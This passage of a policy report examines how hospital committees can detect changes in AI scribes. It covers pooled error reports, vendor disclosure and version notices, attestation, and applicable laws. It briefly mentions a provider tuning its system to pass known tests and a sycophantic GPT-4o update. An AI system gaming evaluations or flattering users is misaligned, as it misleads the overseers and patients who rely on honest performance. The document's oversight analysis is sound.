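Rare, serious errors are the hardest to detect by any of these methods. Suppose a hospital produces 2,000 AI notes a week, and an update raises the rate of serious errors that the signing doctor misses from 1 to 3 per 10,000 notes. Over four weeks, the hospital should expect 0.8 such errors at the old rate and 2.4 at the new one.

Say the committee investigates whenever it receives three reports in four weeks. If errors happen independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. If staff report every error, the chance of at least three reports after the update is:

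1 − e^(−2.4) × (1 + 2.4 + 2.4²/2) ≈ 0.43

Even with perfect reporting, the committee would miss the update more than half the time. It would also have a false alarm in about 5% of four-week periods when nothing had changed. With realistic reporting, a single hospital would have almost no chance of detecting the update.

| Who collects the reports | Share of errors reported | Expected reports in four weeks, before and after | Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting the update |
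| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One hospital | All | 0.8 and 2.4 | 3 | 5% | 43% |
| One hospital | One in ten | 0.08 and 0.24 | 3 | Under 0.01% | 0.2% |
| One hospital | One in ten | 0.08 and 0.24 | 1 | 8% | 21% |
| 200 hospitals | One in ten | 16 and 48 | 30 | 0.1% | Over 99% |

Reviewing notes would not solve the single hospital's problem. By the formula for fresh cases, it would have to check about 78,500 notes from before the update and as many from after it, or nine months of notes on each side.

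The 200 hospitals report errors no more reliably than the single hospital, but together they would often detect the update within a week. In the first week, they should expect 12 reports instead of 4. An alarm set at 11 reports a week would catch the update that week about 65% of the time, with a false alarm about once in 350 weeks. By the end of that week, the update would still have caused about 80 additional serious errors across the group.

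These figures slightly overstate how well pooled reports would reveal a change, because they are based on hospitals reporting at a steady rate. One keen safety officer can file ten reports in an afternoon, so real counts would vary more than in the Poisson model.

### What pooling requires

The hospitals would need to count errors by the same standard. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in the published scribe audits that Fox and colleagues compared, but only 23% in their own audit. Different review standards alone could produce that gap. Clinicians reviewing the same summary also disagree. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed 250 possible omissions from 25 AI-written hospital summaries. At least one considered 141 of these clinically meaningful, but both did for only 71.

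Using the same definitions can narrow the gap. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% at Davis, which also counted by note. When two AI models graded the severity of missing facts without guidance, they agreed barely more than expected by chance. Agreement was much better with a written rubric, but the models and the set of facts were also different.

Each report would need a version label and a record of the hospital's template and settings. Without the label, the pooled reports could show that a scribe had got worse but not when.

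A vendor is a natural host for the pool of reports because it already receives complaints from all its customers, but it has a commercial reason to play down a fault. It also receives complaints only about its own product. If a developer's update made five companies' scribes worse, an independent host would be more likely to notice the pattern.

Hospitals will also want legal protection, because a report of a serious error could become evidence in a lawsuit. In the United States, federal law shields many reports to certified patient safety organisations from use in court. One of these organisations, run by ECRI, has gathered more than eight million safety reports of all kinds. For further protection, a report can leave out the hospital's name, as long as it keeps the product, version and settings.

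### Two objections to pooling

Publicity can increase reports even when the error rate has not changed. In the example, 48 reports could mean that the error rate had tripled, or equally that staff had begun to report three in ten errors instead of one in ten because of a newspaper story, much as media coverage increased reports about Eltroxin.

The host can reduce this problem by looking first at reports that predate the coverage, and by comparing products. A story about AI scribes in general should increase reports about all of them, while a bad update should increase reports about the products that received it. If the story names one product, the comparison can't separate these two causes, and someone has to check a sample of the notes.

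The other objection is that "the same product" may not be the same in each hospital. Suppose the update affects only 20 of the 200 hospitals, because only they use a certain cardiology template. The expected number of reports across the pool would then rise from 16 to about 19, which would look like an ordinary month. If the host knew which hospitals used the template, it could examine those 20 separately, where the expected number would rise from 1.6 to 4.8. An alarm set at five reports would catch the update about half the time. That is worse than the full pool's detection rate for a fault that affects every hospital, but about as good as the rate for a single hospital with perfect reporting.

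### ECRI, the FDA and other shared efforts

ECRI has begun to build such a pool. Its Problem Reporting Network has collected reports about medical devices since 1972, and in August 2026 it added a way to report suspected AI errors, including ones that staff caught before they reached a patient. The service is free and confidential. ECRI investigates each report, tells the sender what it found, and can send hazard warnings to hospitals, manufacturers and regulators. By November it had begun to receive AI reports, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

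On 18 November, ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, also announced an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use. He said ECRI was looking for American hospitals to take part, but gave no timetable, contract value or hospital names. ECRI (2026) followed with a press release on 3 December.

Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, says that participating hospitals will form an advisory group, with recruitment running through March 2027, and that the project will analyse 12 months of data for public dashboards. If the 12 months start when recruitment ends, they will finish in spring 2028. ECRI will also test selected devices in its own laboratory, according to 康 (2026), in *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效*.

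The project may be of little use for AI scribes. It covers AI-enabled medical devices, and a scribe that only drafts notes may not count as one. The British regulator decided that some such products do not. A year of pooled data would also mix many releases of a frequently updated scribe, unless ECRI records versions. ECRI's older reporting network is a better fit because it accepts reports about any AI tool used in patient care.

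Other FDA work is at the research stage and does not yet offer a service that a hospital could call about a strange note. The agency has awarded Cognita Imaging $1.29 million to develop a panel of AI reviewers for AI-written radiology reports and test it on a million examinations (Pennic, 2026, *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*). FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* describes a programme to develop tools that detect changes in a device's inputs, monitor its outputs and help explain declines in performance. The agency is also working with academics on evaluation methods, according to the University of Maryland's *New UMD-FDA Collaboration to Advance Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

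Hospitals are wary of the work involved. The American Hospital Association has asked the FDA to concentrate on higher-risk devices and to address the lack of resources, particularly in rural and safety-net hospitals, according to the trade magazine 24x7. Small hospitals have the fewest people to fill in reports, but they would benefit most from pooling them because they will never see enough rare errors on their own.

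## What would a committee need to be told by the vendor?

To oversee a hosted model, a committee has to learn of a change, judge whether it matters at its hospital, trace its cause and act in time. The hospital's own tests and error reports help, but they are slow and expensive, and the vendor already has much of the information the hospital would need months to infer.

| Information from the vendor | Test it serves | What the committee could do with it |
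| --- | --- | --- |
| A version identifier stored with every output | Learn, trace | Compare notes by version, and find every patient whose note came from a faulty one |
| A map of the companies and models behind the product | Trace | Work out which products a developer's announcement affects, and whom to call |
| Advance notice of planned changes and prompt notice of urgent ones | Learn, act | Test a version before patients are exposed to it, or watch it closely from the first day |
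| A description of what behaviour changed, with before-and-after results | Judge | Aim its own tests at the clinics most likely to be affected |
| Access to the new version while the old one still runs | Judge | Play the same consultations through both |
| Retirement dates | Act | Know how long it can stay on the old version or go back to it |
| Notice of incidents at other customers | Learn, judge | Search its own notes for the same fault |
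| Enough technical access to run change tests | Learn | Notice changes that nobody announced |

### Versions and suppliers

A version identifier for a scribe would be a short code for one combination of speech recognition, model, prompt, filters and settings. The scribe's software would attach the code to each draft, and the vendor would keep a record of what each code stands for. The date of a note would not reliably identify the version because, as Ristea and Mavroudis point out, providers may serve different configurations to different users at the same time, for instance during a gradual rollout. Suppose a hospital produces 2,000 notes a day and a faulty version handles a tenth of its requests for nine days. To find the affected notes, the hospital would have to search 18,000 notes by date but only about 1,800 by version.

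The code could be a hash, a string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Even a one-letter edit to the file produces a different string. Abraham and Bucknall found one hosting company, Replicate, that already identifies each deployment by a hash and keeps old versions available.

The supplier map would list each component of the product, the company that makes it, the company that hosts it, and whether its name is an alias or identifies a pinned snapshot. It would also help a hospital choose a backup. If two scribes run on the same model, a bad update could degrade both, and switching between them would help little.

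The committee needs to know which company hosts the model, because hosts can retire the same model on different dates. Abraham and Bucknall report that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's cloud listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. A hospital that didn't know its model ran on Amazon's cloud could read Anthropic's announcement and rush a switch it had months to plan.

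### Time and access for testing

If a vendor gives two weeks' notice of a change, a committee that meets monthly could easily have no meeting before the change takes effect. Six weeks' notice would leave at least ten days for tests, followed by a meeting before the change.

Anthropic gives 60 days' notice before it retires a model, a commitment that *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) found in the company's documentation but not in its commercial terms. If the hospital gets six weeks of that notice, the vendor has 18 days to adapt its prompt to a new model and test the result. So the vendor should tell the hospital the retirement date the day it learns of it, and send the test results later.

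A hospital with a fixed test set may still need access to the old version of the scribe. If the vendor reports a change in how the scribe handles interpreters, for example, the hospital will want to compare the two versions on new recordings with interpreters. It already has the old version's notes for the fixed test set, but it can get that version's notes for the new recordings only while the old version still runs.

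To run its own change tests, the hospital needs an account where staff can upload recordings without creating patient records. It also needs the results of any automatic checks the vendor runs on the model. Finally, it needs clear permission to test, because six of the nine developers Abraham and Bucknall examined have terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way.

The hospital should withhold some of its test recordings from the vendor. Ristea and Mavroudis recommend a private, rotating set of test prompts, since a provider that knows the tests can tune its system to pass them. A scribe vendor might do this innocently, by using a customer's test cases to improve its prompt.

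Reports of problems from other customers can reach a committee sooner than any of these results. In the heparin outbreak, one dialysis supplier knew of reactions four weeks before the CDC did. If three hospitals told a scribe vendor that planned ECGs were appearing in notes as completed, and the vendor passed this on, its other customers could search their own notes the same day.

### The dossier that drug makers supply

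Drug committees can ask a manufacturer for a dossier, a standard report on the evidence for a product. The Academy of Managed Care Pharmacy (AMCP), an American professional society, has published a template since 2000. In the AMCP (2024) version, the dossier for an approved drug describes the product, the disease and the drug's place in treatment. It then covers the clinical studies, cost-effectiveness, the likely effect on the buyer's budget, and other evidence such as treatment guidelines.

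The committee has to request the dossier unprompted, because it may discuss uses that the FDA has not approved. The FDA restricts how companies promote those uses but lets them answer unsolicited questions. For a drug still awaiting approval, a company can offer a more limited dossier, ideally 6 to 12 months before approval. AMCP describes the template as guidance rather than a mandate, and a manufacturer may leave parts out or decline to produce a dossier.

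AMCP acknowledges that committees often criticise dossiers as lacking independence. *Quality of Clinical and Economic Evidence in Dossier Formulary Submissions* (2007) supports that complaint. Researchers audited the 115 dossiers that drug companies sent to Premera Blue Cross, a health plan in Washington State, between January 2002 and September 2005. Fewer than half contained any economic analysis. Those dossiers included 106 analyses, of which 20% stated all their assumptions clearly, 18% attached suitable caveats to their conclusions, and 8% reported that a competing treatment might be preferable under different assumptions. The researchers found no sign that quality improved over the period.

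These figures are old and come from one health plan, but a scribe vendor has the same incentive to select flattering results. Companies also put more work into analyses of expensive products. Analyses of drugs that cost over $1,000 a month discussed all relevant alternatives 75% of the time, compared with 32% for cheaper drugs. A vendor might likewise send a less detailed notice about a feature it gives away.

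A full audit took about four hours per dossier. A committee could spend that long on a scribe before approving it, but repeating the audit for 26 releases a year would take 104 hours. AMCP's (2026) draft of its next template would have the maker of a biosimilar complete a short form instead of a full dossier, stating whether the approved uses match those of the original drug and listing any other attributes that differ. An AI vendor could similarly supply a full dossier before approval and a short account of the differences at each important change, though no regulator would have checked the comparison first.

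### Which changes should trigger a notice

A duty to report every change would bury the committee. A notice for each new backend code that Ristea and Mavroudis logged on one pinned snapshot would have meant almost three a day. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, argue that reporting everything overloads users, while reporting nothing leaves them relying on habits they formed with an older version. They propose a threshold. The vendor measures the system on an agreed list of qualities at launch and again after each update, and discloses the update if:

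Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε

Here m(t₀) is the set of measurements at launch, m(tᵢ) is the set after update i, Δ is the distance between them, and ε is the threshold.

Comparing each release with the launch version catches declines that are too small to trigger a notice from one release to the next. Suppose each release lowers the share of acceptable notes by half a percentage point, and the vendor notifies the committee of any drop of more than two points. No release would differ enough from the previous one to trigger a notice, but the fifth would be 2.5 points worse than the launch version. If the vendor ships every two weeks, the committee would hear about the decline after ten weeks. Once the committee has reviewed the fifth release, that release can become the new baseline, so that every later release doesn't trigger a notice too.

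A committee would want separate thresholds for its main groups of patients and for the most dangerous errors, such as missed allergies, because an update can pass one overall threshold and still change the advice for some patients. Ferrario and Hatherley imagine a tool that advises emergency doctors on whether to transfer stroke patients to a specialist centre. The vendor retrains it after a scanner upgrade, and accuracy improves slightly, but the tool now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients. Tight thresholds need large test sets. Detecting a fall from 95% to 93% takes about 2,200 notes per round, by the formula for fresh cases. Few hospitals could judge that many, but a vendor with hundreds of customers might.

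No set of tests covers everything, so the vendor should give notice of some changes regardless of test results. Abraham and Bucknall suggest a system for regulators in which a large shift in capability leads to a full re-evaluation and measurable drift leads to updated documentation. The developer would also have to log, within a fixed time, any change to a component such as the system prompt, a filter or the router. A hospital could adapt this by separating the notices its committee must read from a log the committee consults when something goes wrong.

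| Change | What the vendor does | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New model or model version, speech recognition, host or function | Sends a notice with test results | Six weeks before |
| Any other planned change that pushes a measurement past its threshold | Sends a notice with test results | Six weeks before |
| Urgent repair of a safety or security fault | Sends a short notice, then test results | Same day, then within two weeks |
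| Edit to the prompt, filters, retrieval or settings that stays within the thresholds | Logs it under a new version identifier | Same day |
| New chips or serving software with no measured effect | Logs it | When the developer or host tells the vendor |

The deadlines are a starting point for negotiation. If one release in five required a notice, a vendor that ships every two weeks would send about five notices a year and log the other 21 releases. The vendor would decide which row applies and could misjudge a risky change as minor. Ferrario and Hatherley want the vendor to document each decision not to disclose, so someone can review it later.

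### A sample notice

Suppose a cloud host is about to retire the model behind an AI scribe, and the vendor has to replace it. The notice below and all its figures are invented.

| Part of the notice | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Change | A newer language model will write the draft notes. Speech recognition and templates stay the same. |
| Versions | 8.4 (current) and 9.0 (new). The patient record stores the version with each draft. |
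| Reason | The cloud host will retire the current model on 31 May 2027. |
| Dates | Test access opens on 1 April, the date of this notice. The switch is on 13 May. Hospitals can return to 8.4 until 30 May. |
| Test | We ran 1,000 recorded consultations through both versions. Clinicians judged the notes without knowing which version wrote them. |
| Notes that met our standard | 950 before, 956 after |
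| Notes missing a symptom that the patient denied | 40 before, 85 after |
| Notes missing an allergy | 12 before, 9 after |
| Notes recording a planned test as done | 3 before, 5 after |
| Not tested | Children; consultations with an interpreter |
| Reports from early users | Two of 11 hospitals find the cardiology notes too brief. |
| Message for clinicians | The scribe changed on 13 May. Check that the note lists important symptoms the patient denied. |

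The rise from 950 to 956, which a vendor's marketing department would emphasize, could easily be chance. The committee should worry more about notes that omit symptoms the patient denied. Such an omission does not always make a note unacceptable, but a note about chest pain that omits "no breathlessness" could mislead the next doctor. If the hospital's own notes followed the same pattern, about 90 more of every 2,000 would omit a denied symptom. The committee could run its cardiology recordings through both versions before 13 May and test most other clinics later.

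The number of planned tests recorded as done rose from 3 to 5, which is too few to tell whether the underlying rate increased. The committee can see this because the vendor gave counts instead of writing "no significant change". A children's hospital can also see that it has to run its own tests of the model.

Ferrario and Hatherley advise giving each group only the information it can use. Doctors would therefore get a message of a line or two on the screen where they work, the committee would get the summary, and auditors would get the full record.

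### Proving which version wrote a note

A version identifier is only as reliable as the company that supplies it. A vendor could label notes 8.4 without realising that the host had already switched models. Cryptographic attestation backs up the label with a signature from the hardware that ran the model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains the general technique, which for a scribe would work roughly like this:

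1. The host runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor that protects its contents even from the machine's own operating system.
2. The chip calculates a hash of what the host loads into the environment, including the model's weights, prompt and settings.
3. The hospital's software sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the hash, using a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The random number stops the host from reusing an old report.
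4. The environment signs each note. In the scheme from *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), that signature covers the model, the system prompt, the input and the output.
5. The hospital checks the signatures and compares the hash with the one for the version it approved.

The hospital never sees the weights or the prompt, but any change to them produces a different hash. *Attestable Audits* (2025) extends the method to link a model, its audit result, a prompt and the response. A committee could then confirm that the audit results in a vendor's notice came from the same model that writes the hospital's notes.

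The hospital would still have to trust several parties. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, notes that attestation shifts trust to the chip maker's keys and firmware, and to the chip's ability to withstand attacks that extract secrets from its physical behaviour. Ristea and Mavroudis note that the provider must also set the system up honestly. A signature from the model's host does not cover the vendor's speech recognition or anything the vendor does to the note afterwards. *AEX* (2026) proposes signed records for requests that pass through several companies. These records do not prove which weights ran or that nobody added a hidden prompt, and if the signer is dishonest, they prove only who signed.

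Ristea and Mavroudis consider cost the main limitation, because attestation at commercial scale needs suitable hardware, a lot of engineering and a key-management system that the AI industry has not built. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* describes how to reduce some of the cost by using one hardware signature for a whole batch of outputs.

Song's alternative does not depend on the chip maker. The provider gives a mathematical proof that a random sample of the model's calculations was correct, without revealing the calculations. In one test, a proof took 450 seconds of computing on a graphics processor for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. At the default settings, the check would accept an answer even if the provider had skipped just under half of the computation. Lowering that limit to a tenth would take 2,073 samples instead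 of 315 and about 6.6 times as much computing.

Attestation is also sensitive to harmless changes, so someone would have to group equivalent configurations under one approved version. For a scribe that displays no version at all, an accurate version label would be a large improvement, even without cryptography.

### Vendors' objections

Abraham and Bucknall expect developers to resist disclosure rules because the rules would raise costs, invite more audits and reduce flexibility. Vendors also have more specific objections, some of which are partly right.

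Urgent safety fixes cannot wait six weeks, so the vendor should be allowed to make them at once and tell the hospital the same day. If OpenAI had waited six weeks to repair the sycophantic GPT-4o, for example, the delay would have hurt users. American drug law makes a similar exception for stronger warnings on labels. Because a vendor could call routine changes urgent to avoid the wait, it should have to explain the urgency and send test results afterwards.

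Vendors may also fear exposing trade secrets. The committee needs to know which model is in use and how its behaviour changed, but it does not need the weights, the training data or the text of the prompt. Drug companies have worried that unpublished studies and cost models in their dossiers would reach competitors, and AMCP addresses this with a confidentiality agreement. An AI vendor could use one too, provided the hospital remains free to report faults to other hospitals, regulators and bodies such as ECRI, so that reports can still be pooled.

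Details could also help attackers, especially details of filters and security flaws. A vendor can keep the rule that triggers a filter private and still warn that the scribe may now cut off more notes about self-harm. Until a security flaw is fixed, the vendor can reasonably withhold the technical details, but it should still tell the hospital about any effect on the hospital's notes.

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody fully knows how a new model differs from the old one. Willison (2024) quotes Ted Sanders of OpenAI, who described training as "more discovery than invention" and said the company had long wanted to publish notes on each model's differences but did not want to give "false confidence with a shallow story". That is a good argument against a vague paragraph promising better clinical notes, but a weaker one against counts from a stated test, with a list of what the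 vendor did not test. Developers can also publish results for updates within a model version, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* shows. Its safety evaluations cover subjects such as disallowed content and mental health, so a scribe vendor would still have to test clinical notes itself. Even a good notice will miss some changes, so the hospital also needs access to run its own tests.

A small hospital with 25 beds might have one person who handles IT, privacy and AI, and that person could file the vendor's notices unread. Ferrario and Hatherley recommend that hospitals acknowledge each disclosure, so that there is a record of who knew what. But acknowledging a notice does not prove that anyone understood it, and a vendor could use the record to shift blame to the hospital after an accident. It would help small hospitals more if the vendor put the message for clinicians on the scribe's own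 screen and sent the full notice to a larger hospital or shared service that had agreed to review it. The vendor could also move small hospitals to the new version last, after others had used it for a few weeks.

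## Which of that information can a hospital get today?

A hospital that buys a finished AI scribe has few legal rights to be told when the product changes. American and European laws require some companies to disclose changes, but mostly to regulators, the public or other companies that build on a model. For anything else, the hospital depends on its contract with the vendor.

### AI tools that count as medical devices

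The strongest American rules on changes apply to AI tools that are legally medical devices. A manufacturer must generally apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, Congress has let the FDA authorise some future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a plan includes performance requirements for the changes, along with labelling or notification requirements.

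In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer lists the specific changes it expects to make, describes how it will test and release each one, and assesses the risks. The FDA set out these recommendations in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and issued the current version in August 2025. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but must make them exactly as specified, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) points out.

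The December 2024 text covers much of what an AI committee would want to know. A device that must carry a unique identifier needs a new one for each new version. The FDA recommends that the labelling describe the changes made so far, the device's current performance and how users will hear about updates, for instance through a version history. The manufacturer should also tell users about any differences in performance and any known faults that an update fixes.

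The testing advice is also good. The manufacturer should compare each modified device with both the original and the most recent version, which would reveal the slow decline that Ferrario and Hatherley's threshold is meant to catch. If a change fails the agreed test and the change itself is at fault, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the change.

The FDA sets no notice period and does not ask manufacturers to keep the old version running. It recommends leaving unreleased changes out of the labelling, because users might think they had already been made. A committee that wants time to prepare therefore needs a separate notice. The FDA's recommendations are non-binding, although a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan risks having its product seized.

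The scheme assumes that the manufacturer controls the changes. The FDA's worked examples include narrow software tools for skin lesions, ventilator settings and X-rays of feeding tubes. If a device runs on a hosted general-purpose model, the model's developer can change the model, and the manufacturer cannot list in its plan changes that the developer has not yet thought of.

Even a regulated device manufacturer can be in much the same position as a hospital when it uses an outside developer's model. The FDA raised this problem in an August 2026 discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists updates by an outside model developer among the changes the agency is considering how to control. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device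 Oversight* (2026) explains that the outside model can affect a device's refusals, output format and version control, while the manufacturer may have limited access to information about the model.

One of the FDA's ideas is a master file, in which a developer would voluntarily give the agency confidential information about its model. The FDA could use the file when reviewing devices built on that model. Hospitals would never see the file, but they could benefit indirectly, as they do when the FDA reviews a change at a drug factory.

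The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) mentions periodic benchmark tests, clinician review of sampled outputs, and checks for declining performance. Lenz thinks some of these ideas may need new legal powers. The FDA (2026) took comments until 19 October. The consultancy Innolitics stresses in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that the FDA's discussion paper proposes no policy changes, so it gives hospitals nothing they can use yet.

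### Tools outside device regulation

Many general-purpose tools are not medical devices. American law exempts decision-support software for clinicians if it meets four conditions. Two restrict its inputs and exclude, for example, software that analyses medical images. The other two are that the software must support or provide recommendations to a clinician, and must let the clinician independently review the basis for each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

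In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its interpretation of the condition on recommendations. Under its 2022 guidance, software that gave a clinician one answer instead of a list of options counted as a device. The agency now does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate".

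An update to the underlying model may change whether a chatbot needs FDA authorisation. Suppose a chatbot recommends a single antibiotic only when there is no reasonable alternative, and otherwise lists several. If an update shortens its answers and it starts naming one antibiotic every time, it may now need authorisation, even though its vendor made no changes and nobody told the hospital about the update.

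The new guidance no longer discusses two factors that could previously count against an exemption, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*. One was whether the clinician has to decide urgently. The other was automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too much, as the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment did. The exemption depends on clinicians being able to check the software's reasoning, so evidence that they often don't check it seems relevant.

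A scribe that only drafts notes will usually fall outside the device rules because it makes no recommendation. It would also look fairly safe under the framework in the FDA's discussion paper. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), that framework bases risk on how strongly a tool directs someone towards an action and on the consequences of relying on a wrong output. A note that omits an allergy does not direct anyone to act, but the next doctor may rely on it when prescribing.

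### AI inside the patient record

A different federal rule, HTI-1, gives information directly to hospital staff. It comes from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health IT (ONC), which runs the certification programme for patient record software. The rule took effect on 11 March 2024, according to ONC's *HTI-1 Final Rule*. Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency* reports that certified software supports care at more than 96% of American hospitals.

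The rule requires companies that sell certified software to supply "source attributes" for any predictive AI tool they include with it. These attributes cover the tool's purpose, the uses to avoid, how the developer tested it, how well it performed, and how often it is updated and revalidated. The seller must keep this information up to date.

HTI-1 gets information to the people who need it, but only for some of the tools they use. A hospital that buys a scribe from a separate vendor has no claim to source attributes under this rule, even if every note the scribe writes ends up in the certified record. It is also debatable whether a built-in tool that only summarises counts as "predictive", because the definition depends on whether the tool's output supports decisions. A committee that reads that the developer updates a tool quarterly would still not know when a particular update happened.

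Hospitals may lose even this information. ONC has proposed a further rule, HTI-5, which would remove 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revise seven others. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* says one revision would "fully remove" the source attributes, which officials also call the AI model card. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* says they would be cut because the cards have not demonstrated clinical utility and because the White House wants less regulation of AI.

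There is little evidence that clinicians read the cards, and an unread card doesn't protect anyone. But an AI committee is better placed to read them than a doctor with a patient waiting, and for many built-in tools the committee has no other standard source. A better test of the cards' usefulness would be whether committees approve or restrict tools differently when they have the cards.

In August 2026 ONC still described HTI-5 as a proposal, so the HTI-1 requirement stands until a final rule replaces it. Hospitals may get little warning, because the requirement would end on the day the final rule is published (Holland & Knight, 2026). A committee that relies on these cards should save copies now, which would also give it a baseline for later comparison.

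### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers the developers of the most powerful models. When a developer releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one, it must publish the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks, such as the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

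A hospital can read these reports, but it has no more access than the public. Developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and only the state's attorney general can seek penalties. A fault that removed allergies from thousands of notes would be serious for patients, but the law is not aimed at that kind of incident. A small edit to a system prompt or a filter probably would not make a model count as substantially modified, either.

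Colorado's 2024 AI law came closer to giving deployers rights of their own. As passed, it requires developers of high-risk systems to give deployers documentation on intended uses, known limitations and testing. A developer that learns its system has caused discrimination must tell the attorney general and all known deployers within 90 days. The law concerns discrimination in important decisions, including those about access to health care, so it would rarely help with an AI scribe that had started making more dose errors. Legislators have postponed its start once, from February to June 2026, and a hospital should check the current text before relying on it.

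### The European Union

The EU's AI Act comes close to requiring the notices that a scribe vendor needs. Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model to write documentation, keep it up to date and make it available to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market when the duty began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

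Annex XII of the Act lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, release date, acceptable uses, architecture, input and output formats, maximum input length, and some information about its training data. A vendor needs most of this to connect its software to the model. The list does not include a comparison of the model's behaviour before and after a change, so a developer could meet the minimum without mentioning that the new version leaves more out of its summaries.

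The Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Under its transparency chapter, a developer answers a downstream company's request for documentation within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances, and keeps earlier versions of the documentation for ten years. Those earlier versions could help an investigator long after a model is withdrawn. The 14-day limit is less helpful, because a hospital with 2,000 scribe notes a day would produce 28,000 if its vendor waited the full 14 days for an answer.

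The Act reserves the Article 53 documentation for "downstream providers", meaning those who integrate a model into an AI system and supply it or put it into service under their own name. A hospital that only buys and uses a finished scribe is a deployer, so it does not qualify. If the hospital's own IT staff built a tool for discharge summaries on a hosted model, the hospital would probably become a downstream provider and could ask the developer for the documentation. It would also take on a provider's responsibilities for the tool.

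Deployers have duties under Article 26, but only for high-risk systems. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months where they control them, and report serious incidents. Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to state the system's accuracy, its known risks, the changes the provider planned in advance, and the maintenance it needs, including software updates.

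Medical AI is generally high-risk if it is a device that needs an outside assessor's approval or software that triages emergency patients. An AI scribe that only transcribes and summarises is unlikely to be either, so its users usually won't have the duties or receive the instructions that come with high-risk status.

The Act originally set these rules to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing both dates, to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A European hospital should check the amended text before it tells a vendor that Article 13 already applies.

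### England

NHS England expects hospitals to have a process for reviewing new functions in a scribe, and its older safety standards for health software require documents that hospitals can review. DCB0129, the standard for manufacturers, requires the maker of a health IT product to keep a log of hazards and write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the product is acceptably safe. The maker must apply the same process when it modifies a product already in use. A companion standard, DCB0160, requires the hospital to assess the risks of using the product locally.

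These standards apply whether or not a scribe is a medical device, so they still cover the scribes that the British regulator has decided are not medical devices. A hospital can ask the vendor for the current safety case and for the assessment of the latest change. But the vendor can assess only the changes it knows about. If the model's developer alters a filter without telling anyone, the safety case will no longer describe the product accurately.

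### What developers and cloud hosts promise

The published terms of the big model companies are written for their direct customers. For a scribe, that is normally the vendor.

| Company | What a direct customer can fix | Notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | A dated snapshot | Email to active users of a model before it retires |
| Anthropic | A snapshot with constant weights | 60 days before a model retires |
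| Microsoft (Azure) | A model version, with automatic upgrades switched off | At least two weeks before a new version becomes the default; at least 60 days before a generally available model retires, in its 2025 documentation |
| Google | A stable version | Two weeks before a "latest" alias moves, in its 2025 documentation |

Every row in the table concerns a named model version. A vendor that pins its version and reads emailed notices should rarely be surprised by a retirement. The table lists no promise of notice when filters, routing or hardware change while the version name stays the same, and Anthropic tells its customers that such changes happen.

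Documentation is also a weaker commitment than a contract. Anthropic's commercial terms don't include its 60-day notice period, so the company could shorten it by editing a web page. A vendor that had relied on that page to promise its hospitals six weeks' notice could then be in breach through no fault of its own.

A contract can leave much unspecified. Under Google's general cloud terms, as published in 2025, Google may make commercially reasonable updates to its services. It informs customers of a change that materially affects their use if they have subscribed to such notices. It promises 12 months' notice before discontinuing a service, unless it replaces the service with something "materially similar".

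That exception is harmless for a file-storage service, but for a language model it covers most of the changes a committee worries about. The newer model will accept the same requests and produce the same kind of text, so a lawyer could easily call it materially similar, even if it wrongly records planned tests as done twice as often as the older one. The terms have no numerical test of similarity like the one drug regulators use to compare two tablets.

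### Clauses a hospital can ask for

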